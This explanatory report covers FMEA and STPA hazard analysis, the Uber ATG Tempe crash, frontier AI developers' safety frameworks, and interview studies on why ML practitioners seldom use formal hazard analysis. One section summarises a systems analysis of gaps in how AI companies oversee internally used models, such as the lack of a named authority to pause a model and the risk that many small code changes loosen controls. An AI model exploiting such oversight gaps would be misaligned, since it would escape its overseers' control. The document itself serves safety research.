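# Cultural and organisational obstacles to using STPA and FMEA hazard analysis for machine-learning systems

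## How FMEA and STPA work

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) are structured methods for finding how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers in aviation, carmaking and nuclear power use them, but companies that build machine-learning systems rarely do, partly because of how those companies work and partly because of the methods themselves.

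FMEA and STPA are both forms of hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. Hazard analysis is part of safety engineering, the discipline of finding, controlling and monitoring dangerous conditions in a system throughout its life. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the discipline took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in design and in the fit between machines and their users.

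The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and wrote the procedure down in 1949, according to *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE. NASA used it on the Apollo missions, and Ford brought it into the car industry during the controversy over the safety of its Pinto, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019) from the patient-safety organisation ECRI. However, Barsalou (2024) found in *75 Years of FMEAs* that authors disagree about who invented the method and when. Barsalou also found that Ford and Toyota were already using it before 1977, the year in which some of the literature says Ford created it.

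STPA is much younger and came out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that the assumptions behind them no longer cover everything that causes accidents. She reports that STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and carmaking, but less widely in chemical plants and other process industries.

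### FMEA step by step

In an FMEA, a team breaks a product into components, or a procedure into steps, and works out how each one could fail and what the effects would be. Engineers call the analysis a design FMEA when it covers a product and a process FMEA when it covers a procedure.

The central term is the failure mode, a specific way in which a part, function or step can go wrong. In *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues (2002) give a hospital example. If the step is to confirm a patient's known drug allergies, one failure mode is that nobody records them, and another is that somebody records only some of them. A step usually has several failure modes, and each may have several causes.

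The procedure, with small differences between industries, runs as follows:

1. List the functions of the system or component, or the steps of the process.
2. For each function or step, list the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and rate the occurrence, meaning how likely the failure is, from 1 to 10.
5. Note the existing controls that would reveal the failure, and rate detection from 1 to 10.
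6. Multiply the three ratings.
7. Decide on corrective actions, starting with the highest scores, and rate again once they are in place.

The product in step 6 is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A failure's effects can spread, so analysts trace them upwards through the system. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), for decades a standard reference, distinguishes the local effect on the item, the effect on the next larger assembly, and the end effect on the whole system. It defines severity as the worst injury or damage that a failure could ultimately cause.

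A high detection rating usually means that a failure is hard to detect, and this section follows that convention. The worksheet in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2017), for example, reserves 10 for the failures most likely to escape notice. Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures that controls are most likely to catch, although they too treat a high RPN as a high risk. Taken literally, their wording would move a failure up the list for being easy to notice.

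The RPN is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, so it ranges from 1 to 1,000. An example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement analyses how a hospital dispenses medicines. In one failure mode, nurses may bypass the proper procedure for taking drugs out of a storage device, perhaps to avoid a walk. This scores 7 for occurrence, 5 for detection and 8 for severity, giving an RPN of 280, the highest in the example. The proposed remedies include bar-code scanning before each dose. A first dose that reaches the patient before a pharmacist has reviewed the order scores 6 × 5 × 1 = 30. All eight failure modes in the example have a detection score of 5, so their ranking depends only on severity and occurrence.

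The team also has to choose a cut-off, because the RPN calculation doesn't determine one. In an example from the American Society for Quality's *FMEA*, a manufacturer of packaged tablets treated any RPN above 125 as too high and took action until every score was below that.

Many organisations also change the scales. DeRosier and colleagues report that when the US Department of Veterans Affairs tried standard FMEA on health care, the severity score was repeatedly 10, because almost any failure in a care process can injure a patient. The department replaced the three ratings with a grid of four severity levels and four probability levels, which gives scores from 1 to 16. The team then uses a decision tree to consider whether this one failure would make the whole process fail, whether an effective control already exists, and whether staff would notice the problem in time. A score therefore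 has meaning only within the analysis that produced it, and multiplying ratings together has other known weaknesses.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA is based on the assumption that accidents begin when something fails. If so, analysts can study the parts one by one and then combine the results. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the conditions this requires. Each part must operate independently of the others and behave the same way alone as it does in the whole. Feedback loops must not connect the parts, and analysts must be able to examine interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that these conditions held, or nearly held, for older electromechanical systems, but argue that they no longer hold because of software.

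Software causes harm when it carries out instructions that do not suit the situation, not by wearing out or breaking as a physical part does. In 1980, the Department of Defense stated that its FMEA procedure "does not apply to software".

One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which shut down its descent engines 40 metres above the surface even though its sensors, legs, engines and processor all worked. The engines were supposed to shut down as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded during descent, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software engineers had decided to start the landing program early to even out the load on the processor, so the program was already running when the legs unfolded, and it treated the false signal as a touchdown.

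An explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst pellets, which everyone believed to be impossible, and gas built up. When liquid rose too high in a separation vessel, an automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep the liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. In Leveson's analysis, the safety devices worked as designed until the vessels burst. Scientists had once shown the catalyst to be harmless with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed over the years since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

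These accidents motivated STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model behind STPA. In STAMP, harm can come from inadequate control of interactions as well as from component failures, such as a burst valve. A component fails when it stops doing what its designers intended. In an unsafe interaction, behaviours that may each be intended combine to produce a dangerous state.

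A controller, in the engineering sense used here, is a person, program or department that issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses those commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the state of the process. For a human controller, this is a mental model. When the model doesn't match the actual state of the process, a decision that seems sensible can be dangerous. The Moerdijk operators, for example, turned up the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising and no training in start-ups, and the alarms and pressure swings they had seen in the past had not signalled a real problem.

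Management and government are controllers too. Leveson's diagram of Moerdijk includes plant management and, above it, the Dutch regulators, who mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

### STPA step by step

STPA applies this model in four steps. It works downwards from the outcomes people want to avoid, whereas FMEA works upwards from parts.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. They name the losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death, a leak of private information or the failure of a mission. They then derive hazards from the losses. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition separates what designers can control from what they cannot. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind or, often, the location of the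 nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because nobody wants to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance.

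The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Authority runs from top to bottom. In aviation, air traffic controllers sit above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the physical machinery. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. An arrow shows that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback arrives. Drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller who has to make a decision but receives no information to base it on.

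In the third step the team takes each command in the diagram and looks for the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because of one of four faults. The handbook illustrates them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- The command is missing: the brake controller does not brake after landing.
- The command is wrong for the situation: the controller brakes during a normal take-off.
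- The command comes too early, too late or out of order: the controller brakes several seconds after touchdown.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long: the controller releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. Each entry must include the context that makes the control action unsafe, because an action like braking is dangerous only in some situations, such as during take-off. The team records an unsafe control action even if a safeguard against it already exists, because in the worst case the safeguard may not work.

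The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not be carried out. Suppose the brakes do not engage after landing. The controller may have broken down, which an FMEA would also find. The wheels may be skimming over water on the runway without turning, so that the controller's process model still shows the aircraft in the air. Or a wiring error could stop the controller's correct command from reaching the brakes. Each scenario suggests a design change, a test or a new rule, and the team can trace it back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to a loss.

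STPA has no counterpart to FMEA's risk priority number (RPN) and does not estimate how likely a scenario is. If stakeholders rank the losses, the findings are ranked by the losses they are linked to.

### One clinic, analysed with both methods

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Patients send written messages to a clinic, and a machine-learning model scores each one. Messages that score above a threshold set by the clinic's manager go into an urgent queue, and the rest go into a routine queue. Nurses watch the urgent queue all day and read the routine queue once each morning.

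An FMEA of the sorting step yields two obvious failure modes.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message marked routine | Patient waits up to a day for care | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Routine message marked urgent | Nurse loses a few minutes | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |

A missed urgent message scores high on detection because nobody looks at the routine queue until the next morning, whereas a false alarm scores low because the nurse who opens it sees the mistake immediately. The clinic would address missed messages before false alarms, which have an RPN of 42. It could retrain the model to miss fewer messages, or have a nurse skim the routine queue every two hours. If skimming lowered the detection score from 7 to 3, the RPN for missed messages would fall to 108.

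For STPA, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury. The hazard is that a patient who needs urgent care waits too long for a nurse to read their message. The manager is at the top of the control structure and issues two kinds of command, a threshold to the model and a reading schedule to the nurses. The model assigns each message to a queue for the nurses. The manager's only feedback is the nurses' complaints about false alarms. Nobody counts the urgent messages that turn up in the routine queue, so the manager doesn't hear about them.

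The four categories now give entries such as these:

- The model does not mark a message as urgent when the patient describes chest pain.
- The manager raises the threshold while the nurses read the routine queue only once a day.
- The manager raises the threshold in March and arranges more frequent readings in April, the wrong order.
- The manager keeps a raised threshold in force long after the staff shortage that prompted it has ended.

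In the loss scenario for the raised threshold, the model produces many false alarms and the nurses complain. The manager, who sees only the complaints, raises the threshold. False alarms drop, and everyone is pleased. Some weeks later, a patient writes in the afternoon about chest tightness. The model gives the message the same score it would have given before the change, but that score is now below the threshold, so a nurse doesn't read the message until the next morning.

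The harm came from combining a threshold and a reading schedule that were each tolerable on their own. No part failed. The model scored and sorted as its settings required, the nurses kept to their schedule, and the manager responded to the only feedback available. Two remedies follow from the scenario. One is a rule that nobody may raise the threshold without shortening the interval between readings. The other is a weekly check of a sample of routine messages, with the results going to the manager.

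False alarms scored one-sixth as high as missed messages in the FMEA and went to the bottom of the list, but in the STPA scenario they cause the missed messages. A careful FMEA team might well have written "manager raises threshold" in the causes column, which the method allows. But the worksheet scores the two failure modes in separate rows and has no prompt to connect them.

The manager's dilemma is realistic. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested AI tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians had found a clinical hazard in 165 of the messages. One screening set-up detected 85.5 per cent of the hazards but raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages, so about nine in ten alerts were false. A more sensitive set-up detected 93.9 per cent but raised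 878 alerts per 1,000. Staff who receive that many alerts have good reason to ask for a higher threshold.

### What the methods need from an organisation

Both methods need a group of people who know different parts of the system. ASQ's list for an FMEA team includes design, testing, purchasing, sales and customer service. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement would include the couriers who carry medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards, because the pharmacists and nurses may not know what happens on the way. DeRosier and colleagues also want the team to include people who do not know the process, because they are more likely to question accepted practice.

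An STPA team usually works with a facilitator who knows the method, while the other members know the system. Leveson and Thomas write that designers can take the analysis as an attack on their work and insist that an unsafe control action is impossible. They say testers make good members because their job is to find faults. People with long experience of older hazard analysis methods may have the most trouble learning STPA, since they have habits to unlearn.

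The time an FMEA takes varies widely. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) ran eight FMEAs in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours in meetings on each analysis, or 6 to 18 person-hours. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study from a British radiotherapy centre, cites published figures from 30 to 258 hours and notes that few papers report timings. Training takes additional time. In *Failure mode and effects analysis*, an account from a community radiotherapy practice, the facilitator first spent five days on a course.

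Leveson and Thomas describe a large company's first use of STPA, on a new automated manufacturing process. A team of eight, with an MIT master's student as facilitator, finished in three weeks and about 300 person-hours. The whole team met only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the rest of the work took place in individual or small meetings and at the facilitator's desk. A factory line is much larger than a hospital's procedure for glass milk bottles, so the figures do not show which method is quicker.

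Participants may not have even a few hours to spare for an analysis. Staff at the Finnish hospital proposed 19 topics for analysis, but seven produced no results because the participants had no time.

Much of the effort goes into finding out how the system works. An FMEA team needs a list of parts or steps, and the Department of Defense expected specifications, design data and drawings. STPA can begin with as little as one controller, one command and one controlled process, and the team fills in the rest as the design develops. Somebody still has to know who gives which commands and what feedback they receive. Leveson and Thomas say that in most industrial STPA projects, learning how the system works takes more time than learning or performing the method. On one recent project, about a quarter of the time went into technical "what if" questions that nobody had considered before.

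Finally, someone must have the authority to act on the results. In the Veterans Affairs procedure, the worksheet has one column for the person responsible for each action and another for management's agreement. The team meets top management to get every action approved, and an adviser follows up until the last one is complete. In Finland, the head of the unit or process first decided whether an analysis would take place, and three proposals went no further because that person thought the analysis unnecessary.

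The authority to change a design also depends on timing. The Department of Defense noted in 1980 that the greatest criticism of the method was probably that it had done little to improve designs. It blamed analyses done too late and in isolation from the design work. Leveson describes the same problem in complex systems today. She says that once a design is nearly finished, changes cost so much that there is intense pressure not to find a serious problem, and the analysis becomes a formality. The clinic's nurses could identify the raised threshold as a hazard scenario and still be unable to prevent it, because only the manager can change the threshold, and a second daily reading of the routine queue would require paying for more staff hours.

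## How AI companies look for hazards today, and why they rarely use these methods

Hazard analysis became routine in older industries because accidents killed people, regulators wrote rules, courts made negligence expensive, and a profession of safety engineers developed to do the work. AI companies came out of research laboratories and the software business, where those pressures were weak.

### How older industries came to require hazard analysis

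Since 1992, the US workplace safety regulator has required companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to carry out a hazard analysis of each process. Congress ordered the regulator to act in 1990, after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in 1989. Companies must use one of several listed methods, including FMEA, or an equivalent. The team must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method. The company must resolve the findings, record what it did, and renew the analysis at least every five years. Unlike the unit heads at the Finnish hospital, plant managers cannot cancel an analysis they think unnecessary.

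An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, and US rules require the manufacturer to show by analysis that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is extremely improbable. Certification means that an analysis exists and that someone outside the company can demand to see it, but it doesn't guarantee that the analysis is good. Boeing's 737 MAX had been certified before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a flight-control malfunction faster than the crews did.

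US carmakers certify their own vehicles, without government approval before sale, so lawsuits, recalls and contracts did more to push them towards hazard analysis. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. In the 1990s the three big American carmakers required their parts suppliers to use FMEA.

These requirements also created jobs for safety specialists. The US military began to demand formal safety programmes from its contractors in the 1960s, after several missiles exploded in their silos. This gave contractors a reason to employ specialists, who formed a professional society and trained others.

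Software companies faced little of this. They needed no licence to sell a program, and their standard terms disclaimed most liability for faults. They could also correct a mistake after release, often within hours and at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a pressure vessel. So they learned to release early and fix faults as they appeared. AI developers adopted the same habit, and they hired mainly researchers and software engineers, who learn to test code and measure a model's performance but seldom study hazard analysis. Laws and commitments of 2025 and 2026 have begun to change the rules.

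For many products, it is sensible to release first and fix problems later. A bad film recommendation, for example, only wastes the viewer's evening. The policy is unsuitable for systems whose first serious error could kill someone.

### Uber's self-driving unit before and after Tempe

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in 2015 to develop a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars, a modified Volvo with one employee in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually full public account of how a young AI company managed safety.

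The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never predicted her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere except at a marked crossing. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

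ATG's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, so that the car would not stop violently for false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. They had also decided that the car would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

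The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that ATG had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

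ATG employed more than 1,000 people at the time but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, had those duties as well as others. ATG had rules, such as a phone ban and a drug-testing programme, but enforced them unevenly. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an infraction. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

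Meanwhile, ATG had been removing safeguards one at a time. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but ATG switched them off during automated driving because their radar might interfere with ATG's. In the autumn of 2017, ATG cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It reasoned that a new tablet had made note-taking easy enough for the driver to do it instead of the second person. The one-second pause then depended on one person's attention, and research has consistently found that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails.

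The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking may be technically reasonable, and that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on what the other layers can do. These decisions were most dangerous together, as were the threshold and the reading schedule in the clinic example.

ATG already knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had met people crossing away from the marked crossings. Operator training included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. ATG was preparing its operators for an event that its software could not represent. An analysis involving both operators and software engineers would have had a good chance of exposing the mismatch, though this is a judgement made in hindsight and the NTSB did not test it.

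No regulator required such an analysis. The federal road safety agency had published guidance on 12 safety topics and invited developers to submit self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency did not evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. No federal standard required cars to have automatic emergency braking, so switching off the Volvo's system did not violate one.

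ATG stopped road testing the next day and commissioned internal and external reviews. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second pause, let the car brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and braked in time.

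The company also created a safety department, independent of the development and testing teams and led by people with long experience in safety management, one of them from aviation. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. ATG began building a safety management system, the company-wide set of policies, risk assessment, checks and training that airlines use, and expected to finish it in 2024. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more about the safety of its cars. That December Uber agreed to sell ATG to a competitor, Aurora, so it never fully tried the planned system.

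The company set up its safety department after the death, a sequence familiar from chemical plants. One company's history cannot represent a whole industry, and a car on a public road is a more obvious danger than a program on a server.

### What AI developers do now

Companies that build large general-purpose models look for danger mainly by testing the model. A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually run apart from the product and organisation around it. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave or its safeguards fail. Some companies also hold ethics reviews, in which staff compare a planned product or study with the company's stated principles.

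Much of this work falls under a safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists 12 companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. The first shared element it identifies is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new precautions.

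The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and for the automation of research. The lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training. For these models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security measures.

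Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It includes the threats considered, the test results, the precautions in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts write the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

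Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in a similar way, with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. To set a threshold, the company works out the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a threshold. If a model reaches none of them, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable under the framework. If it reaches a critical one, the company applies precautions and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use.

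Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

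### The case for testing the model

Developers have good reasons to work this way. An aircraft's brake controller has one job, and a team can list the ways it might go wrong. People use a general-purpose model in a vast number of ways, many of which its developer never imagined, and nobody could draw a control structure for each. But the developer can test the model's abilities before any of those uses begin. If a model really cannot help with a weapon, it cannot do so in any product built on it. Google DeepMind tries to allow for what others may add later by testing models with extra tools and computing power.

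Tests are also easier to repeat than team analyses. Google DeepMind checks for important changes in capability after a model's later stages of training, and it can rerun automated tests on the new version. The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026. The chemical industry's five-year cycle would be too slow for these models.

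Red-teaming has another advantage when the danger comes from an attacker. FMEA was developed to analyse parts that break by accident, whereas an attacker tries something else when the first attempt fails.

Finally, a company with limited time may be right to concentrate on a few terrible outcomes. Mylius (2025), an advocate of STPA, agrees in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that where earlier work has singled out hazards of particular concern, safety effort should go into preventing those rather than covering everything.

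Testing still requires judgement. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out one research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind also warns that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

The larger weakness is that evaluations test only for problems someone has already thought of, and these are nearly always problems with the model. The clinic's message-sorting model would reach none of the thresholds in these frameworks. Its developer could test its accuracy thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the danger lay in how the clinic used it. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable makes sense for deciding which capabilities to track, but no test of a model measures whether a manager hears about missed messages. The companies have other practices for risks outside their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for instance,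 describes its framework as a complement to Google's wider work on responsible AI. Having such practices does not mean that any of them includes a structured search of the whole system.

### What the published frameworks leave out

Mylius looked for a systematic method of identifying hazards in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. He found references to expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no such method. He points out that the international standard on risk management calls for a systematic approach, and argues that without one a company cannot be highly confident that it has missed no important hazards.

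His finding still holds for the two frameworks that changed most recently. Anthropic now requires each Risk Report to give the criteria for choosing which threats to assess, which is more than many companies disclose, but it prescribes no method for finding those threats. Google DeepMind identifies risks from its internal lists of risk types, its staff's expertise and outside research. Describing an earlier update, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its assessments include "systematic risk identification", but the risk identification section of the current framework names no technique. The company's process for setting thresholds resembles the start of an STPA because it begins with severe harm and works backwards. However, it then asks what the model must be able to do to cause that harm, whereas an STPA team would ask who controls the model and what they can see.

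Mylius answers several objections that companies are likely to raise. One is that they lack the expertise. He replies that training courses and consultants exist, and that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, though this is less reassuring for a company that employs no such person. Another objection is that existing practice is good enough. He replies that nobody can verify the coverage of an unsystematic search. This is true, but a systematic search offers only partial proof of coverage. STPA's four categories may cover every way a command can be unsafe, but only for the commands that the team remembered to put in the diagram. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might find the same problems. He proposes that companies publish the method they use, and that those without one assign one or two people to try STPA on a single threat and record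 what they spent and found.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) read the frameworks in more detail in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They considered FMEA but set it aside because it focuses on individual components. For the frameworks they used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA that engineers apply to a system's early written description, before a design exists. The analyst turns the text into a control structure and identifies who issues each command, what feedback that person receives and how the controllers coordinate. If the text leaves any of this out, the analyst records a gap rather than guessing.

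No AI company publishes a description of that kind, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one for a generic developer from several companies' safety frameworks, other public reports and existing law. They focused on how such a company oversees the AI systems it uses internally. Their control structure had 21 rows, and they found about 50 points where the structure was incomplete or inconsistent.

The gaps were not evenly spread. The public documents contain a good deal about day-to-day enforcement, such as access controls, monitoring and the review of code. They contain much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the people involved. For four duties Carlucci and colleagues could find no named person or body:

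- looking after the policy on who and what may have access to internal systems
- assessing catastrophic risks and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The second of these matters most to outsiders, who might expect to be able to check this work because California law requires it.

A related gap concerns the rules that the technical controls enforce. One control permits only commands on an approved list, but the documents do not identify who writes the list. Reviewers look at each code change separately, so many small, acceptable changes could loosen the controls without anyone judging their total effect. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named authority that could temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but no named authority that could narrow it.

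These results describe a composite, which can hide what a particular company has settled. Anthropic's policy, for example, names the Responsible Scaling Officer as the person who approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and gives that officer and the chief executive the final word on risk assessments. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim to describe any one developer, and they say that other analysts working from the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The figure of 50 therefore depends on one reading, but anyone can check the documents to see whether a duty has a named owner.

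A company may have an owner for every duty and a thorough hazard analysis but keep both private for security or competitive reasons, so their absence from public documents does not prove that they do not exist. Aircraft manufacturers do not generally publish their hazard analyses either, but a certifying authority can demand them. AI developers have begun to arrange something similar themselves. Anthropic commits to giving outside reviewers an almost complete Risk Report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. It wants reviewers who have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities, but does not mention safety engineering experience.

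## What machine-learning practitioners say stands in the way

Companies' published frameworks show which methods they describe, but don't explain why staff adopt some and ignore others. Two research teams have interviewed practitioners about hazard analysis, but both studies were small and did their interviews before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Their findings can be partly checked against later, larger studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI systems.

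### The two interview studies

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three advised industrial clients and one taught software engineering for AI. They included the safety lead of a large autonomous-vehicle company and the co-founder of a start-up. In later slides, Martelaro and colleagues raised the count to eleven interviews and added nine responses to a survey they had just launched, without giving the survey's results. The paper and the slides name the same five obstacles:

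- limited tools for hazard analysis
- a poor fit with modern software development
- machine-learning models that are not deterministic, so engineers cannot foresee everything they will do
- company culture
- time pressure in competitive markets

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022: eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and only two engineers. Participants first described how they assessed the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. The interviewer then introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes and each discussion about ten. Participants also talked through how they would apply the steps to a system they had assessed before.

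None of the 30 practitioners had expertise in safety engineering, and five minutes is too short to learn either FMEA or STPA, so their comments on the methods are first impressions. Their accounts of their own workplaces deserve more weight, because all of them had held their jobs for at least a year and had assessed several systems.

Both studies also cover more than FMEA and STPA. The slides define hazard analysis as any activity that tries to identify and address safety or ethical concerns in advance. Participants in the larger study mostly dealt with harms such as unfair treatment of a social group, and rarely with injuries. Teams analysing physical dangers may meet similar obstacles, but neither study tested that.

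### Tools and the pace of development

None of the eight people in the smaller study described using specialised software for hazard analysis. Their teams used spreadsheets, which someone has to update by hand. When an engineer changes a component, the spreadsheet does not show which hazards depended on the old version. The analysis goes out of date unnoticed, and the team has less reason to consult it. One participant's company knew of such software but would not pay for it, and the participant thought the available products "clunky".

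Poor tools cannot be the main reason formal hazard analysis goes unused. One participant in the study by Martelaro and colleagues worked at a company that ran a formal hazard analysis on spreadsheets. The study also found that formal processes were mainly used in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, which suggests that companies manage with basic tools when they have to. The researchers nevertheless concluded that existing methods go unused primarily because the methods do not meet practitioners' needs. However, they had set out to design new tools, and eight interviews are too few to rank the causes.

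The pace of development is a more serious difficulty. Software teams work in short cycles and change the product in each one, whereas a hazard analysis describes the product at one moment. One interviewee said the work is never finished, because the team has to start again as soon as it has reviewed the existing system. Another had invented a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated to carry out efficiently in the time available. This brief anecdote is more informative than most of the opinions in either study, because it describes an attempt to use a method.

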